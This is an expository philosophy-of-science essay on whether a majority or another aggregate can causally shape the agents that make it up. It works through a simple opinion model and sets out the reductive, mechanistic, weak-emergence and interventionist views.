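# Downward causation in collective systems: can a majority, a ranking or another aggregate shape the agents that make it up?

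## What it would mean for a majority to act on its own members

Downward causation is the idea that a property of a whole system can cause changes in its parts. Philosophers argue about it mostly when discussing minds and brains, and biologists when discussing organisms and their genes. Social scientists encounter it whenever they explain a person's behavior by a majority, a ranking or another aggregate that the person helps produce. Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, describes downward causation as genuine causal influence from higher-level entities or processes on lower-level ones. He adds that the idea meets widespread opposition, even from people who are not strict reductionists (a reductionist holds that the parts and their laws account for everything the whole does).

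The difficulty shows up in a small model of 100 agents, each of whom holds opinion 0 or opinion 1 on some question. At each step, one agent is picked at random and adopts whichever opinion is more common among the others. At the start, 60 agents hold opinion 1 and 40 hold opinion 0. Each of the 40 switches to 1 when it is first picked, and none of the 60 ever switches, so all 100 end up holding opinion 1. Most people would say that the majority made the minority conform.

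Real models of this kind are usually noisier, so agents only tend to follow the majority. The simplest version in *Majority versus minority dynamics*, a 2003 physics paper, takes agents in groups of three. All three adopt the group's majority opinion with probability $p$ and its minority opinion with probability $1-p$. The noise doesn't affect the argument below.

A full description of the population at time $t$ lists all hundred opinions, $x(t) = (x_1(t), \dots, x_{100}(t))$. This list is the micro state. From it anyone can work out the share of agents who hold opinion 1:

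$$m(t) = \frac{x_1(t) + x_2(t) + \dots + x_{100}(t)}{100}$$

The share $m$ is a macro variable, or aggregate, meaning a quantity computed from the micro state. The rule for computing it is a coarse-graining, which maps many micro states to a single macro value and discards detail, in this case who holds which opinion. There are $2^{100}$ possible micro states but only 101 possible values of $m$. About $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ micro states give $m = 0.6$, and each is a realisation of that value.

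Other coarse-grainings of the same population keep different information. "Which opinion is ahead" is coarser than $m$ because it ignores the size of the lead. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, divides a grid of spins (tiny magnets that point up or down) into blocks of four and records only the majority in each block. Applying this to the hundred agents would leave 25 values and, unlike $m$, would preserve some information about where in the population the 1s are.

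If $m$ changes, at least one agent must have changed. Philosophers call this relation between the macro variable and the micro state supervenience. Agents can change without changing $m$, as when agent 3 goes from 0 to 1 while agent 7 goes from 1 to 0. *Making Room for Emergence* (2019) points out that supervenience allows one higher-level property to have many different lower-level bases. Strictly, supervenience is only a claim about what varies with what. Tabaczek, in *The Metaphysics of Downward Causation*, follows Jaegwon Kim in distinguishing this covariation from dependence, the further claim that the higher-level property is there because of the lower-level ones. Both plainly hold for a majority. The share is 0.6 because of what the hundred agents think, and it is hard to see how something that depends so completely on the agents could also act on them.

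### One rule, written twice

Suppose agent $i$ has its turn. It looks at the other 99 agents, and since 99 is odd there are no ties. It takes opinion 1 if at least 50 of them hold it:

$$x_i(t+1) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j(t) \geq 50, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Only individual agents appear on the right-hand side. But the sum over the others is the sum over everybody minus agent $i$'s own opinion, and the sum over everybody is $100\,m$. So the same rule can also take this form:

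$$x_i(t+1) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ 100\,m(t) - x_i(t) \geq 50, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The other agents no longer appear individually in the equation, and agent $i$ seems to respond to the state of the population as a whole, with a small correction for its own vote. With $m = 0.6$, an agent who holds 0 counts 60 others at opinion 1 under the first version, and the second gives $100 \times 0.6 - 0 = 60$. An agent who holds 1 gets 59 either way. The two versions agree for every arrangement of opinions, so watching the agents could never favour one over the other. We therefore can't tell whether $m$ causes anything from whether it appears in the equation.

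The first version also contains an aggregate, because many different combinations of 99 opinions can produce the same sum. An agent who finds 60 others at opinion 1 behaves the same way whichever 60 they are. A reductionist will answer that the sum only abbreviates a list of 99 separate influences, and that adding them up doesn't create an extra cause. Algebra can't settle this disagreement, because if the majority is a cause of what its members do, and more than a summary of the causes, some further fact has to make it so. The dispute over downward causation is largely about what that fact could be.

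Modellers have a lot of freedom in choosing their variables, as published models show. Most opinion models track individuals who meet and adjust their opinions. *A Mathematical Model of Opinion Dynamics with Application to Vaccine Denial* (2025) has an equation only for aggregate opinion and, for simplicity, leaves out explicit interaction between members of the community. This omission doesn't imply that the members have no influence on one another.

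Widler, Kamińska and colleagues (2025) simulated agents who exchange opinions in one-to-one meetings. Their paper, *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics*, reports that downward causation makes the agents converge on the aggregate majority choice. But no agent ever has access to the aggregate, only to the opinions expressed by the agents it has met, so whether the majority causes the convergence depends largely on what "the majority" refers to.

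### Three things people call "the majority"

The word can mean the actual share, $m$. Nobody in the population needs to know it, and in a large population nobody does.

"The majority" can also mean the share of opinions that a particular agent has met, or believes to exist. In the model of Widler and colleagues, each agent keeps a running tally of the choices others have expressed to it and prefers the one with the highest count. Opinions from the agent's own community count fully, while those from outside count for little or nothing. Even without this bias, the tally can give the wrong majority for the population. If 60 of the 100 agents hold opinion 1 and an agent consults nine others at random, there is roughly a one in four chance that most of the nine hold opinion 0. An agent that then switches to 0 follows the majority of those it consulted but moves away from the majority of the population.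 The tally is also part of that one agent's state, so a micro state that covers what agents remember, as well as what they currently think, already contains it.

Finally, there is the published figure, such as a poll result on a screen. It is a physical object outside the agents, and it can be wrong, as when a newspaper prints 70% and the true share is 60%. If readers change their minds because they saw the number, it influenced them in the same ordinary way that a road sign influences a driver. The actual share contributes to this influence only to the extent that the printed figure depends on it. An experiment in which people respond to a displayed percentage is therefore good evidence about the effect of displayed percentages, but a further argument is needed to show that $m$ has any effect.

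### Acting on one's own parts, at once or later

Large things affect small things all the time. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, imagines dropping a one-kilogram vase from his office window. As it falls, the vase pushes air molecules aside because it has a mass that none of its parts has. He concludes that the idea of a large-scale property causing small-scale changes is not in itself incoherent. The problem arises when a whole affects its own parts, which Kim calls reflexive downward causation.

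The two are easy to confuse when talking about majorities. If "the majority" means the 60 agents who hold opinion 1, then one group is influencing another. None of the 40 others belongs to the 60, so the case resembles the stone and the window. But the share $m$ is a property of all 100 agents, including the 40 it supposedly moves, so to claim that $m$ changed their minds is to claim reflexive causation.

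Timing also matters. Suppose that at noon the share is 0.6 and agent 17 holds opinion 1. If the share at noon caused agent 17 to hold that opinion at noon, the influence would be synchronic, meaning that cause and effect occur at the same moment. Kim thinks synchronic influence doesn't make sense, because of a principle he finds plausible: an object can exercise the powers that come with a property only if it already has that property. If agent 17 is still acquiring opinion 1 at noon, one of the opinions that make up the 0.6 is missing, so the population doesn't yet have the share that was supposed to be the cause. He allows that someone who accepts circular causation could reject the principle.

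Diachronic influence runs from an earlier time to a later one, say from the share at noon to agent 17's opinion at one o'clock. This avoids the circle, because agent 17's opinion at one o'clock does not help fix the share at noon. Kim considers such cases common and rather unremarkable. When he walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, all his limbs and organs are in the kitchen ten seconds later. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, likewise sees no problem with diachronic downward causation. The agents' rule has $t$ on one side and $t+1$ on the other, so the idea that a majority influences its members in this model is at least coherent. Whether the majority has any influence is a separate question, since Kim goes on to argue that the micro state at noon already suffices for whatever happens next (the exclusion argument).

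The problem arises even for claims that mention only aggregates, such as the claim that a lead in today's polls causes a bigger lead tomorrow. Kim argues that a cause can bring about a higher-level property only by bringing about the conditions from which the property arises. A sculptor, for example, can make a block of marble beautiful only by giving it the right shape. Likewise, tomorrow's share can rise only if some agents switch. Anyone who believes that majorities reinforce themselves must therefore accept either that a majority changes agents or that "the majority" is just shorthand for the agents.

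### Where the term comes from

Campbell (1974), in *Downward causation in hierarchically organized biological systems*, gave the idea its best-known formulation, though the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, in *Downward Causation*, credits the term to the psychobiologist Roger Sperry, who was writing about brains and consciousness in the 1960s. Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who applied Darwin's ideas of variation and selection to the growth of knowledge and culture. According to Lancaster University's glossary entry *Downward causation (or macrocausation)*, he was arguing against the kind of radical reductionism that explains organisms entirely from their genes upward. His principle is that the laws of a hierarchy's upper levels constrain every process at the lower levels. His levels start with molecules and cells, and Tabaczek quotes him as including "in some instances social system".

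Martínez and Moya (2011) reconstruct Campbell's example, the jaw of a worker termite or ant, in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*. The muscles and their attachments are arranged so that the jaw applies close to the greatest possible force at a certain distance from the joint, as the law of the lever requires. That law applies to the whole jaw and has no place in the chemistry by which DNA produces proteins and proteins build a jaw. But to explain why the ant has this DNA and these proteins, we have to mention levers, because ants with poorly built jaws left fewer descendants. So what happens to whole organisms partly determines which molecules are present in later generations.

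Campbell's example of the ant's jaw differs from the case of the majority more than the shared name "downward causation" suggests. The success of an ant with an excellent jaw affects which DNA later ants carry, but it doesn't change the ant's own DNA. Martínez and Moya stress that this downward influence becomes visible only over two or more generations, and within a single generation they find only the upward path from DNA to jaw. Selection replaces the parts, whereas the agents in an opinion model remain and change their minds. The example therefore makes a decent case that organisms influence the molecules of their descendants over time, but it offers no mechanism by which the share of people holding an opinion could change a person.

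In social science, Hodgson used the idea to argue against taking people's preferences as given, as economists often do. Institutions set incentives and limits, people get used to acting within them, and they may eventually come to prefer what they are used to. He called this "reconstitutive downward causation" and insisted that it involves no mysterious social forces, because institutions can affect people only through individuals' habits and thoughts. He later decided that "causation" was misleading and replaced it with "effects", but he kept the view itself. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation* gives units of measurement as a social example. The laws of physics don't determine the length of the metre, but once a society has settled on it, everyone is supposed to measure accordingly.

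Laws and standards are awkward test cases for downward causation, though, because they come with written texts and officials who enforce them, and these are ordinary causes. A bare majority consists only of its members' opinions, which makes it a harder and more instructive case.

There are four competing views of what it would mean for an aggregate $m$, such as a majority, to act on its members. On the reductive view, only the individual agents cause anything, and $m$ is a convenient summary of them. Interventionists count $m$ as a cause if changing it from outside would change what the agents do next. On the constraint-based view, a whole acts on its parts by limiting which states they can move into. *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems* develops this idea into an account of emergence. On the tuning-based view, which the complexity scientist Jessica Flack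 proposes in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (2017), downward causation begins when agents adjust their behaviour to their own estimates of an aggregate, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

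## The view that only the individuals do any causing

In the model of a hundred agents, suppose that agent 17 holds opinion 0 and 60 of the others hold opinion 1. When its turn comes, agent 17 counts those 60 and switches. On the reductive view, the other agents and the rule that agent 17 follows completely explain the switch, so the majority is not a further cause. The best-known argument for this conclusion is Kim's exclusion argument. *How causal is “circular causality”?* (Schmietendorf, 2026), a recent review of the debate for scientists who study complex systems, traces much of the criticism of downward causation to Kim's work.

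### The exclusion argument

Kim was writing mainly about minds. Suppose a person feels a pain, $M$, because their brain is in a certain state, $P$. The pain seems to make the person pull a hand away, and to do that it has to cause some later physical state, $P^*$. Kim asks why $P$ can't cause $P^*$ on its own.

Kim's first premise is supervenience, in the strong form that includes dependence. There is no pain without some underlying brain state, and the brain state $P$ guarantees the pain $M$. His next premise is the causal closure of the physical world, which *The Downward Causation Argument against Emergentism* (2023) quotes from him as "If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause." So $P^*$ has a physical cause whether or not the pain contributes, and $P$ is the obvious candidate. If a cause is whatever suffices for an effect under the laws of nature, then $P$ counts as a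 cause of $P^*$, because $P$ suffices for $M$ and $M$ supposedly suffices for $P^*$. Kim also denies that $M$ could be the middle link in a causal chain from $P$ to $P^*$, because the pain is there as soon as $P$ is and so isn't caused by it.

Someone could still say that $P^*$ has two sufficient causes. This occasionally happens, as when two bullets reach a victim's heart at the same instant. The remaining premise is that it doesn't happen systematically, since it is hard to believe that everything people do because of a pain has two complete causes. (The comparison with bullets is imperfect, because the bullets are independent of each other and the pain depends on $P$.)

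The argument about pain can also be applied to the majority. Supervenience clearly holds for the share $m$. Closure holds too, because agent 17's switch has a sufficient cause among the agents, namely the opinions of the others, agent 17's own rule and the random draw that picked it. And it would be odd if every switch to the majority had two complete causes, one in the agents and one in their total. So if the share is something over and above the agents, it didn't cause the switch.

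Closure holds in this model because the modeller wrote the rule that way. It is much less obvious that closure holds for real voters, whose opinions also respond to floods, prices and newspapers. The closure of physics doesn't make a population's opinions a closed system. A reductionist can repair the argument by adding these outside influences to the micro state, but then the claim becomes that individuals and the particular things around them do all the causing, which is more plausible but less simple.

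*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) presents the problem as four claims that can't all be true: mental properties are distinct from physical ones; every event has a complete physical explanation; mental properties sometimes explain events; and a complete explanation in terms of one set of properties leaves no room for another. Interventionists, following the philosopher James Woodward, typically reject the last claim. Kim rejects the first wherever a reduction is available. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, he reduces a property by defining it by its causal role and then finding what plays that role. A gene, for example, is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring, and DNA turns out to do this. A property reduced this way keeps its causal powers, because they are the powers of whatever plays the role.

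A share of opinions is much easier to reduce than a pain, since the formula for $m$ already gives the reduction. Kim's argument therefore doesn't imply that majorities cause nothing. The majority at noon did cause agent 17 to switch, if "the majority at noon" is short for how the hundred agents' opinions were arranged at noon. Kim denies that there was a further, higher-level cause. He says that a property we can reduce to a lower level belongs to that level. He suggests that we might keep "downward causation" as a way of speaking, in which we describe the cause in higher-level terms and the effect in lower-level ones.

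The same reasoning is a problem for anyone who holds that only individuals cause things. A voter depends on her cells as completely as a majority depends on its voters, and if physics is closed, the particles in those cells are enough to cause whatever she does. A reductionist can answer that the voter keeps her causal powers because she is nothing beyond her organised cells, but then a majority, which is nothing beyond its voters, would keep its powers too. The exclusion argument therefore gives no special reason to treat people as the level where causing happens, and such a reason would have to come from social science.

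### The vortex

Kim's circularity objection covers fewer cases. Sperry had compared the mind's control over the brain to an eddy in a stream, which carries drops of water along. Kim replies that the eddy is nothing but water molecules moving in a circle. Suppose the molecules' motion produces the eddy and the eddy, at the same moment, produces their motion. If causation is transitive, meaning that whatever causes a cause also causes its effect, then the motion causes itself. Schmietendorf gives this and closure as the two fundamental objections to downward causation.

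A delay between cause and effect removes the circle, as it does with the share at noon and an agent's opinion at one o'clock. The eddy at noon can cause a particular molecule to be on its far side a second later. Kim makes the same point with a bird in flight, another of Sperry's examples. The whole bird's position and direction of motion cause its tail to be somewhere else shortly afterwards. The tail's earlier motion was part of the bird's earlier motion, but Kim finds nothing strange in that. We expect an object's state to help determine its state a moment later.

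The circularity objection therefore rules out only the claim that a majority fixes its members' opinions at the moment those opinions constitute it. Few people who talk about conformity mean this. They usually mean that a majority changes people's minds over time, and the exclusion argument is the only remaining objection to that claim.

### Causation mixed with composition

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that people who talk of top-down causation are usually describing something real, but that it combines ordinary causation between things at the same level with composition, the relation between a whole and its parts. They call this combination a mechanistically mediated effect.

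On this view, a lower level consists of the working parts of a mechanism, whatever their size. A virus that kills a general is far smaller than she is, but it isn't one of her parts, so this is ordinary causation between a small thing and a large one. A heart attack, by contrast, begins in one of her parts. When her heart stops, her other tissues lose their oxygen and fail, and each of these steps is ordinary causation among parts. Her death consists in the failure of those tissues, so treating it as a further effect would count the same thing twice.

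Craver and Bechtel's main top-down case is a man called Hal who starts a game of tennis, after which his muscle cells take up more glucose. On their analysis, playing tennis partly consists in activity at the junctions between nerves and muscles, and this activity causes chemical changes inside the cells. They conclude that the causal steps all run from part to part, and that the game is connected to the nerves by composition rather than by acting on the cells from above.

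A strike ballot shows how this would work for a majority. Imagine a factory with 100 workers, of whom 48 support a strike on Monday. On Tuesday six workers on the night shift come round to the idea, which makes 54. On Wednesday Ana, who had been against it, comes round too, and people say that the new majority won her over. The analysis divides this into three steps:

1. The majority came into being when the six changed their minds. This is composition, because having a majority on Tuesday just is having those six supporters on top of the existing 48.
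2. Two of the six had lunch with Ana and told her that they would walk out. She didn't want to cross their picket line, so she changed her mind. This is causation between individuals.
3. Support rose from 54 to 55. This is composition again, since Ana's change of mind is the rise.

The figure of 54 does not affect Ana at any step. If she had read it on a notice board, the board would be one more ordinary cause.

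Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for not calling composition a kind of causation. We normally take a cause and its effect to be separate, whereas a whole overlaps with its parts. Causation also normally runs in one direction, but a change in a mechanism is always a change in some of its parts, and a change in the parts shows up as a change in the mechanism. They admit that none of this is decisive, and that someone could adopt a looser notion of causation. The later paper *Mechanisms and Downward Causation* accepts the division into causal and non-causal components but argues that their account needs modifying to deal with apparent downward causation.

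Their position is also weaker than the claim that only individuals cause anything, because they assume that higher-level causes exist and reject only causation between a whole and its own parts. On their view, the strike majority could still cause the factory's managers to negotiate. The translation doesn't show whether Ana was responding to her two friends or to the majority, since the steps could look the same either way. She might have been loyal to her friends, in which case the other four didn't matter. Or she might have been willing to join any strike that most of her colleagues supported. News of the majority would still have had to reach her through particular people, but it would hardly have mattered who they were.

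### A majority as a bundle of small causes

The philosopher Mark Bedau starts from similar premises but keeps the term "downward causation". In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he points out that a traffic jam slows down the cars in it, and that nobody finds this mysterious. The jam's causal power is the power of individual cars to block one another, added up across the road and over time. Citing the jam as a cause is another way of describing what the cars do, so the jam can't compete with the cars as a cause or break the laws that govern them. Its effects on a car also come later than the jam, so the causation isn't circular.

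Bedau calls phenomena of this sort weakly emergent if it is also true that someone who knew all the micro facts could derive them, but only by simulation, which means working through every interaction step by step. A strongly emergent property would have causal powers that nobody could derive from the parts even in principle, and Bedau sees no evidence that contemporary science has any use for such properties. In later work he puts the condition for weak emergence in terms of explanation. As Schmietendorf reports it, the micro explanation of a weakly emergent property must be incompressible, so that any shortcut would make it less true, accurate or complete. Even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to go through the same steps.

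Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions, and the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau contrasts this with a simpler rule under which a dead cell comes to life if any neighbour is alive, and live cells never die. Under that rule, it is obvious that a single live cell will grow into an ever larger square.

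By this test, the consensus in the model of a hundred agents isn't even weakly emergent. Nobody needs to run the model to know that a population with 60 agents at opinion 1 will end up with 100. There is even a formula for how long this takes on average. When $k$ dissenters remain, each turn picks one of them with probability $k/100$, so the expected wait for the next conversion is $100/k$ turns. Adding up the waits for all 40 gives

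$$\frac{100}{40} + \frac{100}{39} + \dots + \frac{100}{1} \approx 428 \text{ turns}.$$

Bedau would call this outcome merely resultant. If each agent responded only to its neighbours, as each cell does, there might be no such shortcut to the final pattern of opinions. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau 2008) mentions a social model with local rules, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Its residents know the social class of their immediate neighbours and prefer neighbours of their own class, and this alone can produce large-scale segregation.

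The simple majority and a segregated city are both bundles of individual causes. Incompressibility makes a bundle hard to calculate, which is why scientists so often have to simulate such systems, but it gives the bundle no extra causal power. For Bedau, as for Craver and Bechtel, composition is what makes downward causation harmless. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks that incompressibility isn't enough for emergence either. She also requires the macro states to be compressible, meaning that they are patterned enough to have a shorter description.

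Schmietendorf concludes that the current debate tends to favour reductive readings but is far from settled. For majorities, Bedau's version seems the most attractive of these readings, because it lets us still say that the majority changed people's minds without treating the majority as anything more than people and their effects on one another.

### Coleman's boat

Social scientists have long had a parallel dispute about explanation. Methodological individualists hold that the social sciences should explain events in terms of individuals and their actions, beliefs and desires. Holists think that some explanations have to mention social phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of rising unemployment that leads to more crime. An individualist would say instead that certain people lost their jobs, became frustrated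 at having little money and no prospects, and turned to crime. Some individualists accept the first explanation until someone supplies the second. A related and more recent dispute is about microfoundations, which are accounts of how individuals' beliefs and actions produce a macro-level connection. Individualists insist that every macro explanation needs microfoundations, while holists think that some don't.

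The sociologist James Coleman drew the standard diagram of an individualist explanation, known as Coleman's boat. It has two social conditions at the top and two individual ones at the bottom. *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat* (Little 2012) discusses a version in which the explanation goes down from improved social conditions to people's frustration, across to aggression, and up to revolution. Coleman doesn't accept an arrow straight across the top as a causal connection in its own right. A majority that reinforces itself would fit the same diagram. Today's lead means that a voter mostly hears one side, hearing it changes her mind, and her change of mind adds to tomorrow's lead.

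Although the diagram illustrates individualism, it contains a downward arrow from social conditions to individuals. Little says this arrow represents how schools, norms and institutions shape and constrain people. A strict reductionist has to restate it in terms of individuals, and Craver and Bechtel's analysis shows how. For example, today's lead consists of supporters, and some of them talk to the voter. The upward arrow then represents composition, so the only causation left is individuals acting on one another and on themselves.

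Little, a philosopher of social science, accepts that individuals make up everything social but rejects what individualists infer from this. He quotes two principles from the sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere. The first is that social life exists only because of the people who live it, and the second is that "consequently" we must explain every social fact by direct reference to their actions. Little thinks the second doesn't follow. In his view, we need good reason to believe that some story about individuals underlies a macro-level cause, but we don't have to tell that story each time. We can legitimately explain safety violations in the American nuclear industry, for instance, by organisational failings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He calls this relative explanatory autonomy.

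In a 2018 blog post, Little goes further and says there is real downward causation in society. He argues that people's dispositions change with their surroundings, whereas an electron's nature doesn't depend on the metal it is in. Someone may calculate costs and benefits in one social environment and follow local norms in another. For the hundred agents, this would mean that the population's history could change both each agent's opinion and the rule it follows.

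Reductionists can concede most of this. An explanation may leave out the details of a cause without introducing another cause, and a micro state that includes people's dispositions will also include changes in those dispositions. Little himself holds that norms get their power from the many individuals who follow and enforce them. He argues convincingly that an explanation need not spell out every step, since hardly anyone could explain anything about a large organisation if it had to. But his argument gives much weaker support to the claim that organisations or majorities are causes in addition to their members.

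### Why the aggregate predicts so well

Reductionists still have to explain why an aggregate is often so much more informative than any of the individuals in it. In the model, $m = 0.6$ is enough to predict that everyone will end up at opinion 1, while agent 3's opinion alone is little help. The full list of opinions would also give the right prediction, since we can compute $m$ from it, but nearly everything else on the list would be irrelevant.

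Bedau thinks this sometimes reveals a real structure at the macro level. He imagines a transit strike that fills the roads with cars, so that everyone in an office arrives late. The history of each car explains which cars blocked which. But these histories leave out that the traffic density had passed a critical level, so everyone would have been late even if different cars had been on the road. He doesn't think every macro pattern reveals such a structure. A messy configuration in the Game of Life might happen to send out six evenly spaced moving patterns, and what the individual cells did would then be the full explanation.

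A reductionist can fairly reply that each of the hundred agents follows a rule that counts how many others hold an opinion, regardless of which ones, and that this is a fact about individuals. But Kim also claims that his exclusion argument works if a cause is a condition without which the effect would not have occurred, and the model is a problem for that claim. Agent 17 switched to opinion 1 when 60 others held it, though 50 would have been enough. It would still have switched if any ten of the 60 had held opinion 0 instead, so no single one of them was a cause in this sense. If fewer than 50 of the others had held opinion 1, whoever they were, agent 17 would not have switched.

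## The view that an aggregate is a cause if changing it changes the agents

Interventionists build their account of causation on facts like this one, about what agent 17 would have done if the others' opinions had been different. To find out whether X causes Y, they ask whether Y would change if somebody changed X. X can be a basic feature of the world or a sum of smaller things, so they have no reason to rule out an aggregate in advance.

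Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends downward causation on this basis. An intervention on X is a change that someone or something makes to X from outside, and that affects other variables only through X. For example, a doctor who tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug intervenes on who takes it, because the coin can affect recovery only through the drug. Slightly simplified, his conditions are:

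- Causation: X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in a regular way. The change is regular if, across some range of background circumstances, setting X to a given value always leads to the same value of Y, or to the same probabilities for Y's values.
- Realisation independence: if X is a macro variable, setting it to a given value must have the same effect on Y whichever micro state realises that value.
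- Independent fixability: it must be possible to set X to any of its values while a separate intervention sets Y to any of its own. Only logic, mathematics, the meanings of words and similar structural facts can make a combination impossible in this sense. A combination that merely never happens, because of how causes work, still counts as possible.

If X is also at a higher level than Y, for instance because X describes a whole and Y describes one of its parts, then X is a downward cause of Y.

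Independent fixability is meant to capture the ordinary idea that a cause must be distinct from its effect. Saying "hello" loudly doesn't cause a person to say "hello", because nobody can say it loudly without saying it. Wanting a beer can cause someone to drink one, because people sometimes want a beer and don't drink it, or drink one out of politeness without wanting it.

Woodward thinks these conditions are necessary but probably not sufficient. A variable might meet them and still be too scattered to measure or change as a unit. He would like to require coherence as well, as when a heat bath affects all the molecules of a gas in a coordinated way, but he doesn't know how to state that requirement precisely. A ballot measures a majority well enough, but it is less clear what would affect all the voters in a similarly coordinated way.

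### Clamping a neuron

His main example is the model of the nerve cell by the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. There is a voltage $V$ across a neuron's membrane, and the membrane contains channels that let sodium and potassium ions through. The channels respond to the voltage, and the ions that flow through them change it. This mutual influence produces the brief electrical spike by which neurons signal. In standard notation, the model is

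$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}(V - E_{Na}) - g_K(V - E_K) - g_L(V - E_L)$$

Here $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge and $I$ is any current from outside. Each $g$ is a conductance, which measures how easily sodium, potassium or a small leakage current gets through, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that flow stops. The sodium and potassium conductances depend on $V$.

The channels are parts of the membrane, while $V$ is a property of the whole membrane, so the voltage's effect on the channels looks like downward causation. Hodgkin and Huxley tested for this effect with the newly invented voltage clamp, which supplies whatever current is needed to keep $V$ at a value the experimenter chooses. That makes $dV/dt$ zero, so the channels no longer influence the voltage. When the experimenters chose a different voltage, the conductances still changed, as the model predicts. Molecular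 interventions can also alter the channels while the clamp holds $V$ steady. These experiments show that the voltage and the conductances can be fixed independently, so we don't have to rely on intuitions about what is possible.

The voltage seems to meet the other condition too. The electric fields of individual atoms in the membrane vary from place to place, but if the model is right, how they add up to $V$ makes no difference to whether the channels open.

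Craver and Bechtel object to causation between a whole and its parts. Woodward largely agrees, but he denies that scientists usually mean this when they talk about downward causation. Membranes and channels are things, and on his account only variables can be causes or effects. A channel is part of a membrane, but it is hard to see how a conductance could be part of a voltage. He also criticises Craver's test for composition, on which one activity is a component of another if changing either changes the other. The voltage and the conductances pass that test, as do other pairs of causes that act on each other, so a pair can pass because of feedback rather than composition.

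### Status, serotonin and feedback

A monkey's rank in its troop's dominance hierarchy affects its level of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and its serotonin level also affects its rank. Woodward describes an intervention for each direction. If an experimenter moves a low-ranking monkey to a troop of smaller animals, its rank will rise, and its serotonin should rise too. If the experimenter instead gives the monkey a drug that raises its serotonin, its rank rises.

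Moving the monkey to a troop with smaller rivals changes his rank without directly changing anything inside him. It is a less clean intervention than the clamp, because a new troop also means new companions and perhaps fewer fights, either of which might affect his serotonin whatever his rank. A careful experiment would need to compare him with monkeys that changed troops without rising in rank.

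Both examples contain a causal cycle, in which X causes Y and Y causes X. Some philosophers think the asymmetry of causation rules this out. Woodward replies that every arrow in a diagram can have a direction even if the arrows form a loop. One way to interpret such a loop is to add dates, so that status on Monday affects serotonin on Tuesday, which affects status on Wednesday. Another is to treat the double arrow in $U \leftrightarrow L$ as a pair of predictions. Intervening on the upper-level variable $U$ cuts the arrow from the lower-level variable $L$ to $U$ but leaves $U \to L$, so $L$ should change. Intervening on $L$ leaves $L \to U$, so $U$ should change. The clamp, for example, cuts the arrow from the channels to the voltage.

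Ions cause the voltage to change by carrying charge across the membrane, whereas the agents' opinions at noon add up to the majority's share at noon rather than causing it. So no device could clamp the share at 0.6 and leave all hundred agents free to respond. If the 40 dissenters switched, the share would be 1. The closest an experimenter could get is to hold the other 99 opinions in place and watch agent 17.

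### The conditions applied to a majority

The share of agents holding opinion 1 at noon can't be set independently of agent 17's opinion at noon, because if everyone holds opinion 1, so does agent 17. The share therefore can't be a cause of that opinion. Kim reaches the same conclusion about synchronic influence, but he relies on a principle about when an object can exercise its powers, while this argument requires only arithmetic.

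The share at noon and agent 17's opinion at one o'clock do pass the test. The share has 101 possible values and the opinion has two, and all 202 combinations are possible in the relevant sense. The agents' rule prevents some of them, such as a share of 1 at noon followed by opinion 0 at one o'clock, but a causal rule doesn't make a combination impossible in this sense. Woodward notes that physicists treat a single particle's positions at different times the same way.

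Realisation independence is harder to satisfy. If the share is 0.51 or more, an updating agent takes opinion 1 whichever agents make up the share, and if it is 0.49 or less, the agent takes opinion 0. At exactly 0.5, the result depends on the agent's own opinion. An agent who holds 1 sees only 49 others at 1 and switches to 0, while an agent who holds 0 sees 50 and switches to 1. Setting the share to 0.5 is therefore what Woodward calls an ambiguous manipulation.

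We could remove the ambiguity by using the share among the other 99 agents, which is what the rule depends on. But agent 17 isn't one of those 99, so this would no longer show a whole population influencing one of its own members. We could instead keep $m$ and tolerate one bad value out of 101, since Woodward allows the condition to hold for almost all cases.

A more serious problem is that at any given step, 99 of the agents don't update at all. Suppose that the share is 0.6 and we want to know whether agent 17 will hold opinion 1 after the next step. If it holds 1 already, it certainly will. If it holds 0, it will switch only if the random draw picks it, which has a probability of 0.01. The effect of the share thus depends heavily on whether agent 17 is one of the 60. But after 500 steps, the probability that an agent who started at 0 holds opinion 1 is

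$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

compared with 1 for an agent who held that opinion from the start. So the share fails as a cause of agent 17's opinion one step later, but comes very close to qualifying as a cause of its opinion 500 steps later. Woodward expects results like this, because micro details can matter over short periods and cease to matter over longer ones.

He treats realisation independence as an instance of a more general condition, conditional independence. Suppose that many micro variables affect some outcome $E$, and that a macro variable affects it too. The micro variables are irrelevant to $E$, conditional on the macro variable, if further interventions on them make no difference to $E$ as long as the macro variable keeps the value that an intervention has given it. For the hundred agents, the condition is that

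$$P(E \mid \text{set } x) = P(E \mid \text{set } x') \quad \text{whenever } m(x) = m(x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two complete lists of opinions. Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, uses this condition to decide when a few upper-level variables can replace a large number of lower-level ones. A gas is a standard example. Once we know its temperature, further facts about how its molecules are moving almost never make a difference to the pressure.

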